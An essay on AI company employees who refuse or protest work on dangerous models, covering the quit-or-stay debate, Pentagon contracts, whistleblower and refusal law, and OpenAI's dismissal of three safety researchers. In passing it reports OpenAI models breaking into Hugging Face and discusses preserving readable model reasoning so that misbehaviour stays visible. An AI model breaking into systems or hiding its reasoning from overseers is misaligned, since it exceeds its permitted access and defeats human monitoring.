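| Refusal stops it 2% of the time, but has a 1-in-5 chance of persuading ten colleagues to join, and together they would stop it 30% of the time | 7.6 | 3 | Refuse |
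| Refusal stops it 5% of the time, but there is only a 1-in-5 chance that the model is dangerous, and a harmless model would do 20 units of good | 0.2 | 0.6 | Stay |

People who stay often overlook that if somebody else would do the harmful work, somebody else might do the protective work too. An engineer who justifies building the model by saying she is replaceable can't fairly assume that nobody else would make it safer.

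The ten colleagues show how much one person's example can matter, though the calculation ignores any good they would have done by staying. Her example can also do harm if the most cautious people leave with her, as Hirschman's theory predicts.

The last row covers the case where the objector is probably wrong about the danger. Stopping the release would then usually deprive people of something useful, so she would do better to look for evidence from inside the organization.

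The calculation also leaves out integrity and complicity, and it treats a release as something that either happens or doesn't. Refusals may more often delay a release than prevent it, and a delay can be valuable if the company uses the time to fix a fault. The biggest difficulty is that nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 5% one. If an engineer's answer depends on that difference, she hasn't learned much from the calculation, and it seems reasonable for her to follow her convictions.

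### Quit or stay?

In the autumn of 2026, people worried about AI argued over whether safety-minded staff should leave the leading companies. Alexander started the argument by criticising a position he called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). By his definition, which Zvi quotes, its supporters think concerned employees should quit whatever their role, even if they believe their employer is morally better than its competitors. They also think concerned companies and countries should stop, even if the others keep racing.

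Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause but doubts that governments will agree to one. If they don't, he wants the companies that take the danger seriously to be ahead when AI becomes really dangerous, so that they can use their lead to make it safe. Driving the careful people out of those companies would damage this fallback. Zvi disagrees with most of Alexander's essay but agrees that a pause probably won't happen, and calls this Alexander's strongest point.

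Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that a company can monitor a model closely during training, and delay when something looks risky, only if its rivals are some way behind, because both are expensive. If the leaders paused now, he argues, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also thinks there is no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which makes waiting look less dangerous to him than it does to Coxon. The company Mechanize sponsored the post, although Decker says his views are independent of the sponsorship.

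In a reply to *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a plea for AI staff to resign, one reader who puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 50% still advises them to stay, arguing that a replacement would probably be almost as good at research and care far less about the danger. The reader also wants worried people still working at the labs when many employees try to persuade their bosses to pause.

Some doubt that staying at a company to sound the alarm later would work as planned. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* warns that companies worried about leaks will keep key information for senior researchers and restrict it further as the stakes rise. A junior employee may therefore never see the evidence that should prompt an alarm. Employees also get only one chance to do this, and they need a clear danger to point to.

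A broader objection is that every company can use the same argument. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that Alexander's fallback amounts in practice to the cruder plan of racing ahead because "we are the good guys". Buterin thinks that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and that a world where everyone races to beat the bad guys is dangerous. Alberto writes in *The Singularity Paradox* that this has already happened: people founded xAI so that Anthropic wouldn't win, Anthropic so that OpenAI wouldn't, and OpenAI so that DeepMind wouldn't.

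Alexander could answer that some companies are more careful than others, but it is easy to overstate how much a careful company's participation reduces the risk. Suppose a careful company would cause a catastrophe 15% of the time and a careless one 30%. The careful company's participation reduces the risk by 15 percentage points only if it finishes first, the careless company then causes no catastrophe, and the extra competition hasn't made both hurry.

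Much depends on whether a careful company would succeed. Alexander thinks a really good version of the fallback would work at least 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told him it was "extremely wild" to expect a solution from a lead of 6 to 12 months. Even by Alexander's estimate, the risk of failure could be as high as 1 in 10. Saunders thought a risk of 1 in 1,000 was probably too high for the first nuclear test.

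In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that Alexander's essay attacked the weakest kind of unilateral pause. Irving proposes that one leading company stop research on making its models more capable, move those staff to safety work and products, and resume the research if no other company follows. The company would give up far less than if it closed down. Irving admits that the condition for resuming makes the pause harder in one way, since executives would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals were responding. An engineer could copy the idea by moving to safety work for six months instead of resigning.

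The case for staying is strongest for people who can find faults and get the company to act on them. It is much weaker for someone like Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable, because doing that job well adds to the danger. Anyone who stays would be wise to write down what would make them leave and show it to a friend outside the company, since a large salary makes it easy to keep finding reasons to stay another year.

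### Project Maven and the Pentagon contracts

The 2018 campaign against Project Maven is the usual example of a protest that succeeded. Google staff signed a petition, asked pointed questions at company meetings, and set up an online group to discuss how to protest. Andrias writes in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that "It worked." Staff pressure is the most likely reason Google did not renew the contract, given how many employees signed and how unprepared the managers were.

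The protesters changed what Google did, but they didn't end Project Maven. According to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*, Maven was using an Anthropic model by the time of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI took a contract that, according to the newsletter, permits autonomous weapons. OpenAI claimed its contract protected the limits Anthropic had wanted, but some analysts found wide loopholes in it.

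Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles in February 2025, less than seven years after adopting them. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected internally at the time. In early 2026 he began campaigning against Google's sales of cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security, whose officers had killed at least two people that January. He then campaigned against a Pentagon deal with no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

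In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner describes writing a 25-page counter-proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Experts in military and surveillance law praised it. He sent it to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to policy staff. Junior employees reviewed it, but the senior ones never replied.

Turner also tried to recruit someone Google could not easily replace. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, was Google's 30th employee and helps lead its work on the Gemini models. In 2018 he had pledged not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner persuaded him to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic, then had lunch with him, hoping Dean would threaten to resign if Google signed the deal. Turner guesses that Dean never made the threat, because he would expect such a threat to have put at least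 some binding limits in the contract.

Many other tech workers objected, as Turner did. In February, labour groups that said they represented more than 700,000 workers at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI asked those employers to refuse the Pentagon's demands, according to Futurism's *AI Workers, and Even CEOs, Suddenly Turning Against the Trump Administration*. In April, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to reject all classified work. Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon anyway, and Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 at night. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* lists six other companies with similar agreements, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud division, so all four employers that the labour groups had addressed made agreements with the Pentagon.

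Turner left on 9 June 2026 without another job. He couldn't have expected to stop a contract that Google had already signed. He explained that he "just couldn't do any more work", which is close to what Williams meant by integrity.

Turner concludes that a "seat at the table" doesn't work. He doubts that senior people with a public pledge will ever win a binding provision, since they couldn't win one when their clearest limit was at stake. He also argues that staying silent makes their next promise less believable. He has less evidence about what happened in private. Dean may have argued hard and lost, and Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. The Pentagon also had several other willing suppliers, so Google's negotiators had little leverage. Senior staff may have more influence over a release that the company can delay without losing a customer to a rival.

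### What followed Coxon's departure

Coxon's post about his resignation reached a very large audience. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had largely escaped such criticism until then, which may have made the post more newsworthy. Hubinger publicly agreed in direct response to the post, so Coxon prompted at least one well-informed colleague to speak out.

The companies were already moving toward a slowdown before Coxon resigned. Amodei had signed a letter on slowing AI development in July, and OpenAI had paused some of its training in August. Within days of the resignation, Amodei and Altman had both backed a slowdown. Zvi's *AI #197* records that by December Amodei had published a second essay with proposals for legislation, and OpenAI had let in outside evaluators. Coxon may have sped up these changes, but nothing published so far shows that he did.

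Coxon didn't stop the work he objected to. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that Anthropic had a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, on the market by the time of its share offering in November. Coxon's refusal failed if judged only by whether it prevented a release, but if he hoped to warn the public, it went much better than most resignations do.

Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks public criticism works partly because companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. In a recent case he describes, Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law that would have made it very hard for the government to halt dangerous training. After fierce criticism online, the company said it would rewrite the part that overrode state laws. Wiblin thinks the changes it has offered are too small, since states apparently still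 couldn't stop a model's training. He urges Anthropic's employees to keep up the pressure, which they can do from inside only if they stay at the company.

### Refusing together

A manager can replace one engineer far more easily than twenty. Suppose each of twenty researchers would have a 2% chance of stopping the release alone, but all of them together would have a 60% chance. Refusing together would then avert an expected 60 of the 100 units of harm in the earlier example, which is much better than staying, even if staying would avert 20. They also don't have to choose immediately, because they can continue their safety work while threatening to stop.

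Some AI staff are trying to build this kind of power. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff supports employees who want to organise and is studying ways to do it. Astral Codex Ten recommends a union or something like one, which could be as informal as two colleagues with a sign. The group's bargaining power would come mostly from the scarcity of top researchers, not from labour law.

Besides organizing joint refusals, the proposed union could demand that a company let in independent evaluators by a fixed date or reveal how much computing power it gives to safety research. It could also help executives make believable promises by threatening to protest if the company broke them. Even a deal between staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would leave Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek free to build the system, so Alexander sees such deals mainly as a starting point for industry standards and government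 action.

Organisers may not have long. Lovely points out that AI researchers are trying to automate their own work, and will lose their leverage if they succeed. Alexander thinks this could begin as early as next year. In May, DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise, partly over military uses of AI.

The employee letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, had many more signatories, who asked for much less. OECD's *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development* (2026) counted over 1,100 from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the number later passed 1,300. They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei had signed, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* adds that Anthropic endorsed the letter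 as a company.

The letter addresses the worry that someone else will ship the system, because a government could slow every American developer at once. But it is a petition rather than a refusal, since it did not commit the signatories to stop work, and an employee who signs alongside the chief executive isn't defying the company.

Organised pressure, like a strike, can still involve conscientious objection. A researcher who would refuse to build a dangerous system even if she were alone is still an objector when colleagues join her. Other members may have more ordinary motives. Alexander suggests that a union begin by opposing AI that automates AI research, partly because researchers who aren't worried about safety would also like to keep their jobs. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) describes a petition at Meta, with over 1,600 signatures, against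 the company's use of employees' computer activity to train its models, and its supporters had their own privacy to protect.

The hardest case is someone who will refuse only if enough others do. She may sincerely believe that helping with a release is seriously wrong if she could prevent it and merely regrettable if she can't. She still looks like a bargainer, because she will do the work if too few others refuse, and Williams and Kutz would both think she gives too much weight to her chances of success. But when enough others do refuse, her refusal fits the working definition, because she then believes that going ahead would be seriously wrong and refuses for that reason.

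## What protects a developer who refuses, and what could employers offer?

A developer who refuses to help with a release may lose her job, whether she acts alone or with colleagues. Many laws protect people who report a danger, but far fewer protect people who refuse to work on one. Suppose an engineer warns a regulator about a model, then refuses to connect it to the company's systems. A law against retaliation (punishing an employee for objecting, reporting or refusing) might stop the company from firing her for the warning but not for the refusal.

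### When the work would be unlawful

In almost every American state, employers can dismiss staff "at will", for any reason or none, unless a contract or a specific law prevents it. Courts in most states make an exception for dismissals that would undermine public policy. A California court recognised such an exception in 1959, in the case of a union official fired for refusing to lie to a committee of the state legislature.

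An employee who refuses because she thinks a product is dangerous has a harder case to win. Grace Pierce, a doctor who directed research at the drug company Ortho, objected in 1975 to a diarrhoea medicine for infants and elderly people because it contained a lot of saccharin, which some scientists suspected of causing cancer. The company took her off the project and she resigned. In Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical (1980), the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that a professional code of ethics can sometimes express public policy, but it ruled against her. The company couldn't have tested the medicine on people without the Food and Drug Administration's permission, and the judges feared chaos if one doctor's conscience could decide whether research continued.

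An AI developer who brought the same case could answer the point about the Food and Drug Administration, because a model doesn't need approval from any American agency before its release, but she would have more trouble answering the point about chaos.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects an employee who tells a government agency, or a manager with the power to investigate, about something she reasonably believes is a breach of the law. It also protects her if she refuses to take part in an activity that would break the law. But a California appeals court held in 2019 that an employee who refuses must show that the activity would actually have been unlawful, so she can lose her case even if her mistake was reasonable. The section does not protect an engineer who refuses to release a dangerous but lawful model.

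California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, may have made some dangerous releases unlawful when it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. An engineer who refused to help release a model in breach of the framework could therefore argue that she was refusing to break the law. The argument is new, and a court might reject it. She would also have to prove the breach, which is difficult when the framework lets the chief executive accept the remaining risk.

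A company can weaken this protection by loosening its framework. For about eight weeks in early 2026, Anthropic's pledge to pause training if it lacked adequate safeguards may have been legally binding in California. After the company dropped the pledge in February, an engineer could no longer rely on it.

### Laws for people who report

SB 53 also has whistleblower sections, which cover reporting but not refusing. Large developers must set up anonymous reporting channels for their staff, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes. An employee may warn the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager if she reasonably believes the company has broken the Act or is creating a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage,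 from one incident.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Late amendments limited the protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Critics objected that other people at an AI company may notice a danger first. Coxon, for example, worked on pretraining and might not have qualified.

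Congress has been considering a broader law, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, whatever their role. They could report what they reasonably believed to be a breach of federal law, a security flaw that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An employee who won her case would get her job back, compensation and double back pay. No employment contract could take these rights away.

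The U.S. Senate bill lists the acts it would protect, and all of them involve giving information or helping an investigation. If an engineer sent her manager a memo about a dangerous model and then declined to work on the model, the bill would protect her for sending the memo but not for declining the work.

The bill had not passed by early November 2026. Its main sponsor, Chuck Grassley, tried to fast-track it by unanimous consent in late September, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Any single senator can block such a request. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, as Sayidali and colleagues describe. If the bill doesn't pass before the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to start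 again. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, so the bill's Democratic sponsors would have a good chance of reviving it.

Another federal bill could weaken the argument from SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would replace the California, New York and Illinois safety laws for the most powerful models with federal rules (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, its Democratic co-author was reworking it to override only state laws less strict than the federal rules (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

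### When the work is dangerous

American workers have a federal right to refuse some dangerous tasks. At a Whirlpool factory in Ohio, maintenance staff had to walk on a wire-mesh screen that hung above the floor to catch falling parts. In June 1974 one fell through and died. Two weeks later, two colleagues refused to step onto the screen. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift, and both received written reprimands.

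In Whirlpool v. Marshall (1980), the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld a Labor Department rule that protected workers who refused dangerous tasks. The danger must be of death or serious injury, a reasonable person must agree that it is real, and there must be too little time to call in an inspector. Where possible, the worker must also have asked the employer to fix the problem. The rule covers only dangers to the worker who refuses, so it usually wouldn't protect an engineer who refuses to connect a model to the internet because it could endanger other people.

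Congress has gone further for truck drivers. A driver may refuse to operate a vehicle if he reasonably fears that its condition could seriously injure him or the public, provided he has first asked the employer to repair it. Lawmakers could adapt this rule to AI, though a judge can check a truck's brakes much more easily than a claim that a model might escape its developers' control.

Since 2022, section 740 of New York's Labor Law has let employees refuse to take part in an activity they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity is lawful. Sayidali and colleagues note that most other states protect only reports of legal violations. An engineer in a company's New York office may therefore have a right that a teammate in San Francisco lacks. She would still have to persuade a court that the danger was specific, which would be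 easier if a test attack had succeeded than if she had only a general fear of superintelligence.

### Conscience and joint action

Federal discrimination law also protects some refusals based on conscience. Employers must accommodate religious practice unless doing so would substantially burden the business. The federal agency that enforces this rule counts moral beliefs as religious if the employee holds them as strongly as others hold traditional religious views, a test it took from Seeger and Welsh. Dev's belief about imposing risks on people without their consent might qualify, but Ana's estimate of the danger probably wouldn't.

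Employees who act together have other rights, even without a union. In 1962 the US Supreme Court sided with seven machinists fired for walking out of a freezing workshop. But the law mainly protects employees trying to improve their own working conditions. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board ruled against two nursing home employees who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they were concerned for the residents, not themselves. Researchers who walked out to protect the public could lose for the same reason.

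American labour law also protects a full strike more than a selective refusal. Employees who refuse particular tasks while still working and collecting pay generally lose its protection. The law excludes supervisors and managers, and many of the senior researchers with the most bargaining power supervise other people.

### Britain and the European Union

British law protects employees who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if it isn't catastrophic, as long as they reasonably believe that the danger exists and that reporting it is in the public interest. Employers also may not dismiss an employee for taking appropriate steps to protect "other persons" from a danger that the employee reasonably believes to be serious and imminent. In 1999 the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "other persons" can include the public. The case involved a chef who had refused to cook food he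 thought unfit to eat. An AI developer could cite the case, but would have trouble showing that the danger was imminent if the model might cause harm only months later. A British objector might also claim discrimination on grounds of belief, as Nicholson did over climate change.

The European Union protects people who report breaches of its AI Act. An employer that punishes them afterwards has to prove that it acted for another reason. But EU law gives developers no general right to refuse work because it endangers the public, and the rules on dismissal vary by country.

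In a German dispute much like Pierce's, two doctors at a drug company refused to work on a treatment for nausea because the company had noted its possible use against radiation sickness in a nuclear war. In 1989 the Federal Labour Court ruled that an employer must take an employee's conscience into account when assigning work. Judges should ask whether the employee could have foreseen the conflict when taking the job, how badly the employer needs that person to do the work, and whether more conflicts are likely. An employer that has no other suitable work may still be able to dismiss the objector.

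| Law | Does it protect reporting a danger to the public? | Does it protect refusing the work? |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Only if the employee reasonably suspects a breach of law | Only if the work really would be unlawful |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for catastrophic risks, if the employee works on risk | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | No |
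| US workplace-safety rule | No, only workplace hazards | Only if the worker faces death or serious injury |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, on the same condition |
| US labour law | Only when employees act together over working conditions | A joint walkout over working conditions, but not refusing selected tasks |
| EU whistleblower rules | Yes, if it involves a breach of the AI Act or other listed laws | No |
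| British employment law | Yes | Only if the danger is serious and imminent |

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A law against retaliation helps only if the employee can show why the company dismissed her. The OpenAI executive who lost her job in January 2026 had opposed "adult mode", a planned ChatGPT feature for sexual content, and had raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI accused her of discrimination, which she denies, and says her dismissal had nothing to do with the concerns she raised. It dismissed her a few weeks after she objected, which makes its explanation harder to accept but doesn't disprove it.

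More is public about the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed on 1 October 2026. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak had led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve their ability to read a model's written reasoning, because that reasoning can reveal misbehavior. Jasmine Wang was a co-author. In the summer of 2026, all three worried that new designs would let models reason without writing as much down. Balesni drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs and says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

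Meanwhile, Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the outside evaluator investigating how the company's models had broken into Hugging Face. METR had hired Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, to help. Korbak and Greenblatt talked on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni also sent Greenblatt a version of his proposal without company secrets. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it.

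On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of a suspected leak. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carried the Wall Street Journal's account, reported that security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

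OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It said it generally kept individual employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

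All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak wrote that managers told him in person that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says managers told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says they told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes the reason for Wang's dismissal hard to understand.

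OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks, whatever the three researchers thought about safety. The design of its models is one of its most valuable secrets. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* also reports that the dismissals came weeks after the arrest of a man accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR, but the company signed an agreement with METR and three other evaluators the following month.

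In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article written with Turner and the whistleblower advocate Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) points out that OpenAI dismissed METR's contact two days after signing a White House accord that called for independent evaluation. Twenty House Democrats then asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

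Neither account fully explains the known facts. Balesni has suggested a third possibility. Part of him wished it had been only "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", he wrote, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. If that is what happened, OpenAI could sincerely deny retaliating and still have frightened its staff. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns.

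The three researchers had raised concerns and talked to an outside evaluator, but none had refused to do any work. Even if OpenAI did punish them for this, the law might not help much. Neither SB 53 nor the pending federal bill protects employees who disclose a danger to private evaluators like METR. The researchers' warnings inside OpenAI are more likely to be protected, provided they reasonably believed the danger was serious enough.

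### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Safety researchers handle sensitive information every day, so an employer that searches their messages will often find a broken rule. That rule violation may be the real reason for a dismissal or an excuse for it. It can also be both, if the company would have forgiven the same violation by a colleague who never complained.

An employee could answer by showing how the company treated other people. Suppose 40 employees used an unapproved messaging app, and ten of them had criticised the company's safety work. The company dismisses three people, all of them critics. If it had picked three of the 40 at random, the chance of all three being critics would be about 1.2%. That would be strong evidence if the breaches were equally serious, but the critics' breaches may have been worse because they told outsiders more. The company has the records that could settle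 the question, and an employee can usually see them only by suing.

The burden of proof matters a great deal in such a case. Under California's section 1102.5, an employee must show that her protected act contributed to the dismissal. The employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The pending federal bill would adopt much the same rule from aviation law. This rule helps employees when the employer had mixed motives, because they needn't prove that it had no other reason for the dismissal, though a company that has documented a real policy breach can still win.

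Employers could make their explanations for dismissals easier to believe by always giving written reasons and by asking an outside lawyer to review any proposal to fire someone who had raised a safety concern in the past year. The lawyer could compare the case with similar breaches by other staff without making company secrets public. Korbak has asked for a simpler measure, clear rules on how employees may talk to auditors.

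### What an employer could offer

Reassignment without penalty is the easiest arrangement. The engineer hands the task to a colleague and keeps her pay and her schedule for earning shares. Her manager should leave the refusal out of her performance review, because a company can punish objectors by never promoting them. Wicclair's conditions for hospitals, such as early notice, would work here too. The company still needs to deal with the danger she is worried about.

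Robinson wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants. The companies could also copy the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedures for handling disagreement among its staff. An employee who helped prepare a document but disagrees with it can record a "non-concurrence", and her reasons stay on file with the document. If she disagrees with an established position, she can submit a "differing professional opinion". A panel of colleagues reviews it, and she can suggest one of the members. A senior official then makes a decision, which the employee can appeal.

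Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the plant could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected his opinion and then his appeal, and the plant kept running throughout. Peck went on working for the agency as an instructor.

A similar procedure might have helped at OpenAI before the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times, two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. Constantin reports that the lawmakers complained that OpenAI left these warnings out when it answered an earlier letter. Under the nuclear regulator's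 procedure, the two employees could have demanded a written decision, which would have been much harder to leave out.

Card's proposal for medicine, a board that examines an objector's reasons, could also work at an AI company if some board members came from outside. An independent evaluator who already has access to the company's systems would be a good choice, because that person wouldn't own shares or need much new information. But when Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", it told employees to share information with them except on subjects such as model architectures, which it thought had a high risk of leaking. A board with the same restriction could not have examined Balesni's concern, which was about the model's design.

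Workers in some dangerous industries have stop-work authority, which lets anyone halt a job that looks unsafe until somebody checks it. US federal rules have required it on offshore drilling operations since 2013. The authority does little good if people are afraid to use it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon had it in 2010, but nobody used it to stop the job before a blowout killed eleven of them.

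An AI company could let any employee pause a training run or release for 48 hours while a committee looks at the evidence. If 500 employees had this power and each had a 1% chance of using it by mistake in a given year, the company should expect five mistaken pauses a year, or ten lost days. OpenAI lost 11 days of work on its most capable models after the incident of 20 September alone, so a pause that prevented one such incident could save more time than it took. This power would be less useful for stopping a model that is already causing harm, because staff would need to act within minutes.

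AI companies have published much more about reporting safety concerns than about refusing work. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades the companies on safety, found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Under its safety framework, Anthropic has let staff report suspected breaches anonymously since 2024. But neither company's framework appears to let an engineer decline work on a model without penalty, or let an ordinary employee pause a training run. OpenAI documents its safety committee's reasons, which comes closest to the nuclear regulator's procedure, but it doesn't promise dissenting staff a written answer.

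### The employers' objections

Employers have good reasons to limit the right to refuse work. An employee who expects to be fired for poor performance could invent a safety objection and then call the dismissal retaliation. Others might use the right to avoid tedious work. A company can reduce such abuse by giving objectors equally demanding work instead, and by making clear that an objection doesn't excuse poor performance on their other work.

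Leaks are harder to deal with because an objector has to explain her reasons to somebody, and those reasons may include details that could endanger the public if passed on, such as the design of an unreleased model or a method for breaking into computers. Employers can fairly insist that she use approved channels, as long as those channels reach someone outside the management team that wants the release. Otherwise she may have to choose between staying silent and leaking.

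Delay costs money and may let a less careful competitor get ahead. These are good reasons not to give every employee a permanent veto, but weak reasons to refuse a two-day pause or to stop one engineer from switching tasks. Employers could reasonably give employees a broad right to step aside, a limited right to pause the work, and no right to cancel a release on their own.

A right to refuse is hardest to accommodate on small teams. If only four people know how to keep a large training run going, two refusals could stop it, and the right would become something like a veto. The company could ask the team about likely objections before the run starts and train other people to take over. If that isn't possible, it could ask for better evidence before excusing someone in the middle of a run. But even without a right to refuse, the same people can stop the work by resigning, and the company would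 then lose them for other projects too.
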